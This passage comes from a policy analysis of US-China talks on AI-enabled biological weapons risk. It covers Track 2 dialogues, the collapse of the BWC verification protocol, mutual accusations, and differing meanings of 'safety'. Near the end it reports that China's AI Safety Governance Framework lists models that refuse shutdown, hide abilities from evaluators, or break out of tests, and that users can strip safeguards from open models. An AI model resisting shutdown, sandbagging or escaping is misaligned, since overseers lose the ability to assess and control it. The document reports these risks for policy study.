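The remaining call is about mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. NTI and CACDA say nobody should ever create them and ask for national and international rules to guard against the risk. This is the firmest commitment in the statement, and it may have been one of the easier ones to make because nobody has built such an organism, so neither country would have to close a laboratory or give up an industry.

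The other calls leave governments more discretion. The two organisations want screening to be mandatory but "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so each country could write its own rules. They also ask experts to develop common standards for dual-use research that governments could consult. A government could support both measures without giving foreigners access to its laboratories.

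The signatories wrote about misuse by non-state actors but left out the hardest subjects, which are weapons research by states, the Biological Weapons Convention, inspections and open-weight models. Yassif and Dai also addressed their calls to "the international community" and did not specifically ask Washington and Beijing to add biology to their official AI talks.

These omissions probably made agreement possible. A Chinese arms control association is unlikely to sign a public text that its government strongly opposes, so Dai's signature suggests that Beijing can at least tolerate discussion of bioterrorism and AI. It does not show that Chinese officials would want to discuss the subject with American officials, who might then ask about Chinese state laboratories. NTI says the two organisations will continue the dialogue.

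### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of these unofficial exchanges on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. CISS counts 14 rounds of talks since October 2019 and three research reports on AI terminology. An agreed vocabulary is useful because the two governments have used "misuse" to mean different things.

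The dialogue started with national security in general and has moved closer to the biological question. In February 2026 CISS met Brookings in Munich and, separately, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Misuse of AI by non-state actors was a main topic at both meetings, according to the introduction to the Chinese edition of CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). Two of that edition's six essays by Chinese scholars, those by Zheng and Qi Haotian, also appear in English in the Brookings collection, with Chan's essay and one by the American defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. Readers in both countries can see much the same argument, which is rare in this field.

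Chan lists seven ways non-state actors could misuse AI, from phishing to autonomous drones, and calls biological weapons particularly concerning. He proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on their answers about biology. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who have tried to use AI for harm, and to set up emergency channels, which could be valuable if an attacker tried to make an attack on one country look like the work of the other.

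The guidelines fit biology best because they deal directly with safety arbitrage. Sharing information about suspects would be harder. Chan suggests passing on examples of what users asked and what the model answered, but in a biological case those examples might be the material both governments want to suppress. Companies would also have to hand over customer information that might reach a rival government.

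Qi accepts most of Chan's argument and describes cooperation against such misuse as a matter of shared security, not a concession to a rival. He sets three conditions for this cooperation. First, the two countries should concentrate on specific dangers, such as the misuse of biology, and leave ideology aside. Second, they should go step by step, perhaps starting with each country separately adopting safeguards for what models say about chemistry and biology. Third, the measures must not hold back development, especially in poorer countries. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and safeguards than broadly limit the spread of AI.

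His last condition could cause disagreement later. American officials worried about pathogens might see limits on the most capable open-weight models as a narrow safety measure, while Chinese officials might see them as a barrier to development. Qi's formula would allow restrictions on "clearly defined high-risk applications", but the two governments would still have to agree on which applications those are.

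O'Hanlon is more doubtful than the other contributors that agreements can be enforced, because laboratories and computers are so hard to monitor from outside. He still sees promise in screening and in "societal verification" of leading scientists' work. He thinks these measures will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to live together. His position makes cooperation on biology depend on the largest dispute in the US-China relationship, whereas Qi wants to protect that cooperation from such disputes.

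Zheng thinks even a successful US-China agreement would not be enough, since terrorists could use models from elsewhere. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines first and then take them to the United Nations. He wants to follow the example of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions, which he considers largely symbolic but still proof that the two sides can agree about unacceptable risks.

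### A modest exchange between governments

MacCarthy and Schonander ask for much less in a proposal published through Brookings in July 2026. They want government specialists from the two countries to meet regularly and share what they know about testing AI models and making them safer. One subject on their short list is weapons-related misuse, which explicitly includes biological weapons.

The proposal calls for "parallel" action, an idea borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, rather than a negotiation. Each government would adopt safety measures it thought sensible, without making them conditional on what the other did. On biology, an American specialist might explain how evaluators check a model before release, and a Chinese specialist might describe a different method. Either side could then copy what it liked. The two sides could also contact each other between meetings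 if something urgent happened.

This plan is cautious even compared with those of other people who favour talks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the dialogue could define red lines on biosecurity and other subjects. Chris McGuire wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for now, though red lines might come later, after the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

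The plan suits biology because neither government makes promises that inspectors would have to check. But a government could attend every meeting, learn about the other side's methods and change nothing at home. The exchange would also work badly if one side sent diplomats and the other sent engineers, so under the plan both delegations would combine senior officials with technical experts.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe keeping safeguards in place on modified copies of open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem that the two countries could usefully work on together. But they advise Washington not to press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see the request as an attempt to hold back its industry. The talks could therefore help developers make open models safer without deciding whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

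Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange of testing practices. This is close to part of what the two writers had earlier proposed, though they had named biological weapons among the risks to test for.

### From unofficial agreement to official talks

Experts who meet unofficially can agree on things that would be risky for officials to accept. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results and may use them or walk away. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy and joined several such discussions in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly because they don't have to reach a public consensus.

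The same freedom means that the participants give up less by agreeing. A professor who says that AI could help bioterrorists does not have to disclose what a national laboratory is doing or order a company to change its model. The participants also probably believe in dialogue, since they keep coming. Edelman reports that the Chinese are among those who have told the American side that they are concerned about AI and biology. He is less sure that the presidents could discuss "something that sensitive", which he calls a tall order.

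Unofficial discussions have sometimes influenced official ones. China broke off direct military talks with the United States after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that the Americans used unofficial "Track 2" meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then took the ideas back into formal negotiations, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says years of quiet unofficial discussion made the 2024 nuclear statement possible.

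Both accounts come from participants, who tend to think their meetings mattered. Beran's is more convincing because she describes each step and was in government at the time. But it also shows how much depended on official demand. The White House already wanted military talks and used the unofficial meetings to explore how to get them. Talks on biological risk would need a similar sponsor inside both governments.

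Access to governments does not guarantee a good result. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva talks, but Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague and another former official, calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. After four and a half years of unofficial discussion, the two delegations evidently still had no common agenda.

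Some conditions have improved since then. Seth Center, who led the State Department delegation in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that a body of Chinese researchers now takes the risks more seriously and that Chinese leaders speak about safety a little more openly. But some Track 2 participants told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with their work than earlier administrations had been. Scott Kennedy, who runs unofficial talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that such talks can help prepare for official ones, but that they need some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

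The presidents also influence the experts. Before the September summit, Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on US-China Relations, said her organisation was considering how to use whatever Trump and Xi said together as a starting point for its next unofficial meeting on AI. Sacks wanted the two governments to signal at a high level that they needed to work together on dangers such as cyber and biological risk. The reported readouts from the summit did not mention biology.

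## Suspicion over biological weapons as the obstacle

Each government has publicly questioned whether the other obeys the ban on biological weapons. This suspicion may explain why official readouts omit biology even though experts consider it an obvious subject for talks. A diplomat who proposes discussing pathogens invites questions about his own country's laboratories. Neither government appears to have given this reason publicly, so it is inferred from how both have behaved when biological weapons came up elsewhere.

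### How the inspection talks collapsed

In 1995 members of the BWC began negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty that would have made countries declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to some of them. By 2001 the draft had grown to 343 pages and was full of brackets marking disagreements. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part accepted his text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

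The United States then rejected the biological weapons protocol. On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the protocol would not achieve its aims and that no amendment could fix it. His speech, printed in full in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), is still the clearest official account of why inspecting biology is hard.

Mahley's main argument compared biological weapons with chemical weapons, which do have an inspection system. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have legitimate uses, but a limited number of plants make them, and those plants are recognisable because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Countries can therefore declare every plant, and if inspectors find an undeclared one, that is itself suspicious. In biology, almost any facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley estimated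 that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the number kept changing.

Under the protocol, countries would have declared only some of these sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of the declared sites. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also have been to countries with large biotechnology industries, and these countries were the least likely to be building weapons. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

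He also feared that inspectors would learn too much at innocent sites. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and declaring all of it would have shown an enemy what American forces could and could not protect themselves against. Companies also had secrets to lose, since a factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market. If a company covered its equipment, as the draft allowed, a competitor or hostile government could claim that it had something to hide.

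Inspectors could well have learned both too little and too much. A visitor to a vaccine plant, for example, might work out how much it can produce but not what it produced last month. Still, the countries that backed Tóth's text presumably thought an imperfect check was better than none. Mahley had no alternative ready, but he promised that the United States would develop other ideas over the following months.

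The American refusal may not have been the only threat to the protocol. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to remove the protection for business secrets and abolish export controls among members. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, reported suspicions that some countries had rushed to endorse the text to "score cheap points" before the expected American rejection. Whitehair and Brugger reported that autumn, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, that the United States had opposed the whole idea of a legally binding protocol as well as the draft, and that the talks had collapsed.

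At a review conference later that year, China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable", according to the Acronym Institute. On the last afternoon, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* describes how the proposal caused an uproar and delegates suspended the conference for almost a year.

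China still uses the episode against the United States. Its diplomats regularly call for new negotiations on a binding protocol with verification and blame Washington for blocking them. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers made that demand in a joint statement and also questioned American military biological work abroad. China has risked little by supporting inspections, however, because American opposition has kept that support from being tested. How much access China would give foreign inspectors to its own military laboratories is unknown.

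### What Washington says about China

Without inspectors, governments judge one another's compliance from intelligence, scientific publications and members' annual declarations of their own activities. In its annual report for 2024, the US State Department (2025) assessed that China had run an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the treaty in 1984, so on this account it broke the treaty for several years. China has submitted declarations since 1989 but has never acknowledged such a programme, and the State Department says it cannot tell whether China has dismantled it.

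The current charges are more cautious. The State Department says that Chinese military medical institutions researched toxins and biotechnology with possible weapons applications in 2024, and that China's declarations leave out work on marine toxins. It says this "raises concern" about China's compliance, whereas it states outright that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty. American officials accuse China of failing to disclose a past weapons programme and of doing suspicious research, but not of having biological weapons now.

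The accusation now includes artificial intelligence. The State Department judges that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. That is a fairly weak claim, since any country with competent biologists could probably do the same. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless presented this capability as actual use, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

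Small changes in the official wording are hard to interpret too. In 2024 the State Department said that China "continued to engage" in activities with potential weapons applications (The Washington Times, 2024). A year later it said in its main finding that China "previously engaged" in them, although its analysis below the finding still described research during 2024. Chinese officials could read the new phrase as a retreat from the earlier claim or as careless drafting.

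The two governments used to discuss these suspicions directly. American arms control officials arranged a video conference with their Chinese counterparts for 2020, but the Chinese did not appear, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Beijing had refused such a meeting for the first time in four years. Beijing refused again the following year, according to The Washington Times (2022). *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly describes one meeting postponed in 2021 and another cancelled in early 2022.

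These meetings are some of the best evidence on whether suspicion is an obstacle. American accusations about China's compliance date back to 1993, yet officials still met to discuss them in the late 2010s, so suspicion alone did not prevent talks. The refusals came after the pandemic began, when relations were worsening on almost every subject, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to disputes over biology.

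### Fort Detrick and the laboratories abroad

Chinese accusations against the United States are older than the treaty. In 1952 China and North Korea accused American forces of using germ weapons in the Korean War. The United States denied it, and Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 describe the evidence as fabricated. Chinese officials also point out, correctly, that after the Second World War the United States gave the Japanese scientists of Unit 731 immunity in return for data from their experiments on prisoners in occupied China.

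China's accusations now focus on Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland. The base was the centre of the American offensive biological weapons programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969, and it now houses the army's main biodefence laboratory. In 2019 federal regulators halted the laboratory's work with dangerous pathogens because of safety problems, including how it treated waste water. After COVID-19 spread, Chinese officials used the shutdown to suggest that the virus might have come from there. In March 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, wrote that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan, and in 2021 China asked the World Health Organization to investigate the base. No public evidence connects Fort Detrick with the start of the pandemic.

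Beijing has also objected to US-funded laboratories in other countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and claimed to have found American weapons research there, Zhao demanded that Washington explain what he called 336 biological laboratories under its control in 30 countries. American officials reply that the laboratories belong to the host countries and that the money helps them detect disease and secure dangerous samples, some left over from the Soviet programme. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Lucas Fluegel, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Russian claims as disinformation in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

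The United States has better evidence for its accusations than China does. The State Department can point to particular research and to gaps in China's declarations, while no public evidence supports the most serious Chinese charges. This difference matters less for diplomacy than it should, because both governments have put their accusations on record and would find them awkward to withdraw.

### The dispute over COVID-19

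The most public of these disputes is over the origin of COVID-19. In April 2025 the White House launched a web page presenting a leak from a Wuhan laboratory as the true origin of the virus. Later that month the Chinese government published a white paper rejecting the accusation. The paper cited a 2021 joint study with the World Health Organization, which had concluded that a laboratory leak was extremely unlikely. It also suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States earlier than the US government admits, and called for the next stage of the search to take place there.

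American intelligence agencies are much less certain than the White House about the origin of Covid-19. By 2023 four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, with low confidence. The Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, also with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. The Central Intelligence Agency was undecided until January 2025, when it favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. Low confidence means that an agency thinks one explanation more likely but that its information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

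The agencies agreed in 2023 that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. An accident during ordinary research could be a terrible safety failure, but it would not violate the BWC. Politicians often blur this distinction. If an American moves from laboratory accidents to weapons in one conversation, a Chinese official may reasonably conclude that he is being asked to answer for both.

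President Trump connected the pandemic to biological weapons in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He called on every country to end the development of biological weapons and blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also offered a new way to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

### An AI system to check the treaty

Trump told the assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He planned to meet other leaders about the project, according to NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025). The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The arms control blog The Trench was unimpressed by its content, titling its analysis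 *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025).

Trump did not explain how the system would work, but specialists have suggested much more modest uses for AI. Fluegel mentions scanning public information for signs of secret programmes and helping poorer countries prepare their annual declarations. Such tools might ease one of the problems Mahley described in 2001, because software could track tens of thousands of laboratories, along with their publications and purchases, far more easily than a team of diplomats could.

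AI would be of limited help in judging whether suspicious research is part of a weapons programme. If software flagged a Chinese military hospital because its staff had published on toxins and bought new equipment, somebody would still have to find out why by questioning the staff or visiting the site, and a visit might not settle the matter. There are also few confirmed weapons programmes from which a system could learn what cheating looks like. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but that none expects it to close the verification gap in the Biological Weapons Convention by itself.

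The INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warned in December 2025 that AI used to strengthen verification could also help governments and others evade it. A system that "everyone can trust" would also be hard to build. If an American company trained it, China would have to rely on a rival's software to assess its own military laboratories. If the two countries built it together, each would learn which signs the other looks for.

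Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant". China does not seem to have made a public response that drew similar attention. It had asked for verification for years and could have welcomed the American change of position, but doing so would have meant supporting an initiative that Trump had announced alongside an accusation about Wuhan. If China did stay silent, it may also have been only because there was no detailed plan to respond to.

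Fluegel wrote in December 2025 that the administration had taken no further action since the speech, and he urged diplomats to use the next meeting of the treaty's working group to hold Washington to its word. The group, which is discussing ways to strengthen the treaty, met in Geneva from 9 to 13 February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In March the US under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that his staff were trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term". His testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), describes this ambition but not a design for the system.

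DiNanno also told the senators that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable to be effective. That condition is hard to meet in biology, where the administration's own proposed solution does not yet exist. Before the September 2026 summit, senior American officials also doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). An agreement on AI-enabled biological risk would face both objections.

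### Why defence looks like offence

An army laboratory that wants to protect soldiers from a toxin needs a sample of it. Its scientists have to learn how the toxin harms the body and test possible treatments on animals. A laboratory working on a weapon would begin in much the same way, with similar staff and equipment. The two projects diverge later, when the weapon-makers need large quantities of the toxin, devices to spread it and troops trained to use them. The State Department counts such devices, training and plans among the likely signs of a weapons programme. By the time a rival could detect them, the programme might be well advanced.

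The treaty reflects this overlap by banning pathogens and toxins only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Two laboratories could hold the same material and only one would be breaking the law, depending on what each meant to do with it. The State Department admits in its section on Iran that it has difficulty telling permitted from prohibited research there. AI may make the distinction even harder, since scientists can do more of the early work on a computer, where satellites and inspectors have even less to see.

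American biodefence has also raised such suspicions. In September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without a live agent, to understand the threat. US officials called the project defensive and legal, an explanation they would hardly have accepted from China.

Suspicion over biological weapons creates what political scientists call a security dilemma. One country expands its defensive research because it does not trust its rival. The rival cannot tell what the new work is for, so it prepares for the worst by expanding its own research. The first country takes this response as proof that it was right to worry, and both can end up closer to having a biological weapon even if neither wants one.

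Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, applied this reasoning to AI on the eve of the September 2026 summit. He notes that biological weapons are not obviously attractive to governments because, although they may be cheap and devastating, they are also slow and unpredictable. Whether a state wants them therefore depends less on what its scientists can do than on its wider strategy, including its search for security or prestige and its leaders' need to stay in power. If the strategic situation changes, its interest in them may change too.

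Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders respond more to their interpretation of ambiguous signals than to objective facts. They tend to assume the worst, and suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. American politicians and company leaders say openly that they want to stay ahead of China in AI and keep it from sharing in the gains. Some of them also say that the technology might end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages could see their exclusion as a threat and wonder what else the United States might do with its lead, including in biology.

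This would make American AI policy a cause of biological suspicion even if no American laboratory changed its work. The argument is plausible, but Paxton presents it as a possibility and gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have reasoned this way. American concern about biological attack appears to be growing. CGSR (2026), a summary of a biosecurity workshop from the Center for Global Security Research at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, says that two years earlier few people had worried about how well the United States could deter such an attack. It now recommends deterrence strategies for particular kinds of attack and attacker. A Chinese planner might see these as prudent defence or as preparation for a biological conflict.

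Suspicion can also be justified. The Soviet Union joined the BWC in 1975 but went on developing biological weapons on a huge scale, as President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992. Western suspicions had been correct. American officials who remember this have a reason to want more than reassurance from Beijing, and they cannot use Paxton's argument to tell whether a rival is frightened or dishonest.

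Washington and Beijing distrust each other at least as much over nuclear weapons as over biological ones, yet they reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024. The security dilemma helps explain the difference. Both governments admit to having nuclear weapons, so they can discuss how to control them without confessing to anything. Because both deny having biological weapons, a government that offered to limit a military biological activity would first have to admit that the activity existed, and the other might treat the admission as evidence of a violation.

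### Whether talks about terrorists avoid the quarrel

People who favour talks respond to this suspicion by focusing on threats from others rather than from the two states. MacCarthy and Schonander want the governments to discuss how to keep biological weapons away from "bad actors". Analysts quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks* said Trump and Xi share a fear of AI-designed bioweapons. Bessent took the same approach in September 2026.

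Agreeing that bioterrorism is bad would probably work as a way to open the conversation, as it did for the organisations behind the February 2026 joint statement. Officials would find it harder to decide what to do about bioterrorism.

American and Chinese officials might begin by discussing which biological knowledge an AI model should withhold, for which they would need at least a rough list of dangerous agents. If the Americans listed marine toxins, the Chinese might recognise them from the State Department's complaints about China's military hospitals. If China wanted to restrict certain kinds of virus research, the Americans might suspect that it was trying to find out what US biodefence laboratories were doing. Officials could limit this problem by starting from a list that both governments already use for other purposes, such as controls on dangerous pathogens, but they would then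 have little to say about new threats that AI might create.

Laboratories are hard to keep out of a discussion of bioterrorism because a terrorist may get material or training from one. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. A Chinese delegate could raise the case even in talks limited to non-state actors, and an American could reply by asking about laboratory safety in Wuhan.

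Private actors can cause a dispute between governments even when no terrorism is involved. Investigators in California found an unlicensed laboratory, run by Chinese nationals, that held infectious agents and mice. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated and wrote a report. According to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, the case strengthened fears in Washington that "adversarial actors" could obtain or mishandle pathogens on American soil. American politicians treated the case as part of the contest with China, although it seems well suited to cooperation between the two countries' police.

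Reporting incidents would raise the same difficulty at a worse moment. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) looks to public health for a way to handle AI dangers. Countries have long warned each other about outbreaks that might cross their borders, which makes the comparison attractive, but the United States and China still argue about the warnings China gave, or did not give, in the first weeks of COVID-19. If an unusual disease appeared near a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to decide whether to report it through an AI channel before knowing the cause. A prompt report might help contain the outbreak but also give Washington the first evidence for a new accusation.

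Even a suspicious conversation with a chatbot can raise the question of whether a state is involved. When companies look for biological misuse, they have to guess at the user's intentions, and Anthropic has used clues such as the person's country and institution, according to Paxton. If an American company told its government about worrying questions from someone at a Chinese university with military connections, American officials would not know whether the person was a lone criminal, a vaccine researcher or part of a weapons programme. Passing the name to Beijing might warn the people they suspected, but withholding it would give China reason to doubt that the talks were really about non-state actors.

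The accusations would cause less trouble in talks about how AI companies test their models or how sellers of custom DNA check their customers, because officials would not have to name a laboratory, an outbreak or a suspect.

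## Distrust of each other's motives as the obstacle

Even a discussion of testing methods requires each government to believe that the other mainly wants safer AI, and many people in Washington and Beijing don't believe it. American sceptics think China uses talks to gain time and later breaks its promises. Chinese sceptics think the United States calls its policies "safety" when their real purpose is to keep China behind. Both can cite real events. The quarrel began over hacking, chips and Taiwan, but it now extends to biological risk because the two countries also compete in biotechnology.

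### The sceptics in Washington

Kimmel writes that for some American policymakers, "the top AI safety risk is China itself". By his account, they believe China has little reason to make concessions in direct talks and may gain from long ones, because nothing changes while the two sides negotiate.

In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis for the Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) calls it "ironic" that China asked both countries to "honor our words" after the May summit. He lists Chinese offences including industrial espionage, intellectual property theft and exports of fentanyl ingredients. He wants Washington to start from a "presumption of denial" when China proposes trade or investment deals, and he names biotechnology and AI among the sensitive industries. Harding is not writing about safety talks, but an official who starts from that presumption when a Chinese company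 wants to invest in a laboratory will probably keep it when Chinese diplomats want to discuss pathogens.

Bessent shares some of these doubts. He warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. In his November speech in New York he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. After the Shenzhen summit he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

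American support for the talks may depend on the American lead in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. If Chinese models caught up, the two countries would have more reason to compare safeguards, but an American president might find it harder to agree to talks.

### What happened to earlier promises

The sceptics' best example is the cyber accord of 2015. During Xi's state visit to the United States that September, he and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, so whether a break-in violated it depended on what the hackers meant to do with the stolen files. Kimmel calls the accord short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the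 other to judge intent. American security companies reported fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had begun before the accord, and by late 2018 US officials openly accused China of violating it.

A promise about state laboratories would have the same weakness, since the legality of biological research also depends on its purpose. The example is less relevant to talks on terrorism. In 2015 each government promised to restrain its own hackers, who were useful to it, but neither government has a comparable use for a terrorist with a pathogen.

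After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended work with the United States that included cooperation against cross-border crime and illegal drugs. Neither government gains from drug trafficking, but Beijing was willing to give up that work to show its anger about Taiwan, which is worrying for people who want to base talks on a common enemy. Kimmel notes that relations had also suffered major setbacks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet.

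Talks on AI and biology could stop just as suddenly, but perhaps not for good. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks fifteen months after Pelosi's trip. Specialists who meet twice a year to compare testing methods could resume after a break that long. An interruption would do more harm to an emergency channel, which has to work on the day someone needs it.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a line meant for crises. The Chinese military did not take the call, and China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Americans saw the crisis as a reason to talk, but the Chinese seemed to regard the call as a favour that Washington had not earned.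 Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could also go unused.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had shown both governments the danger of not communicating. Washington used it to contact Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks, and Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The United States and China have had no scare comparable to the missile crisis over AI or an engineered pathogen.

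The United States has also let a dialogue lapse. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the second round of the Geneva AI talks never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that an American promise lasts only as long as the administration that made it.

Recent events also test the claim that China uses talks to stall. Shortly before the September summit, the Tsinghua scholar Xiao (2026) suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao presents this as a way to protect the talks, but an American sceptic would see it as the delay that sceptics had been warning about.

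On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. So far the talks have not prevented new American restrictions, but they have continued despite them.

Kimmel calls the sceptics' complaints "fair points" but doesn't think they rule out cooperation. He would begin with low-stakes exchanges of information and move to harder subjects later. This approach suits biology because exchanging testing methods is useful even if China keeps none of its promises, provided that the Americans learn something and don't mistake the meetings for protection. It is less suited to the incident channel, which depends on the other side answering.

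### Two meanings of "safety"

At the May summit, both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they explained the phrase differently. According to Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, the White House connected it with fairness, reciprocity and a list of trade deals, while Foreign Minister Wang Yi connected it with respect for China's "core interests", of which Taiwan is the most sensitive. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. If Washington sells weapons to Taiwan, Beijing can therefore accuse it of breaking a commitment that Washington doesn't think it made.

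AI vocabulary has the same problem, and Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" is an example. The Chinese word *anquan* makes the problem worse because it means both "safety" and "security".

China's AI Safety Governance Framework shows how much the word "safety" covers. The government released the third version in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An American who tests models would recognize much of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The committee describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators or break out of a test into real computer systems. It also acknowledges that users can weaken or remove the safeguards on open models, and that developers cannot then repair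 every copy.

The same list of risks includes models that produce illegal information, a category that in China extends to political speech. It also includes foreign export controls, so by this definition American policy is a danger to AI safety. In the section on supply chains, the committee accuses "certain countries" of using their technological monopoly and unilateral measures to cut off chips, software and tools.

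The American sceptics are right that Chinese officials mean more by "safety" than American officials do, but the two meanings overlap. Negotiators could avoid much of the argument by describing an event instead of using an adjective like "controllable", whose meaning people can dispute for years. "A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon" needs much less interpretation, which is an advantage biology has over many other subjects.

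The Framework also covers biological misuse. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That is close to the danger Bessent named a year later. The preface to version 3.0 concentrates on automated cyberattacks, digital dangers that spread into the physical world and systems that improve themselves, and does not mention biology. The omission suggests that other dangers had become more urgent to the drafters, but a preface is not a full list of risks, so it does not show that the committee had stopped worrying about biological weapons. The committee also calls for research into shared standards for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which could include biological misuse.

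The Framework is nonbinding guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no legal right to observe. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but a company that only publishes a model's weights may not count as providing a service. American officials therefore cannot tell from the Framework's warning about biological weapons what Chinese developers test for. They could find out by asking, which would be a better use of a first meeting than debating definitions.

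### What a rival could learn from a biological test

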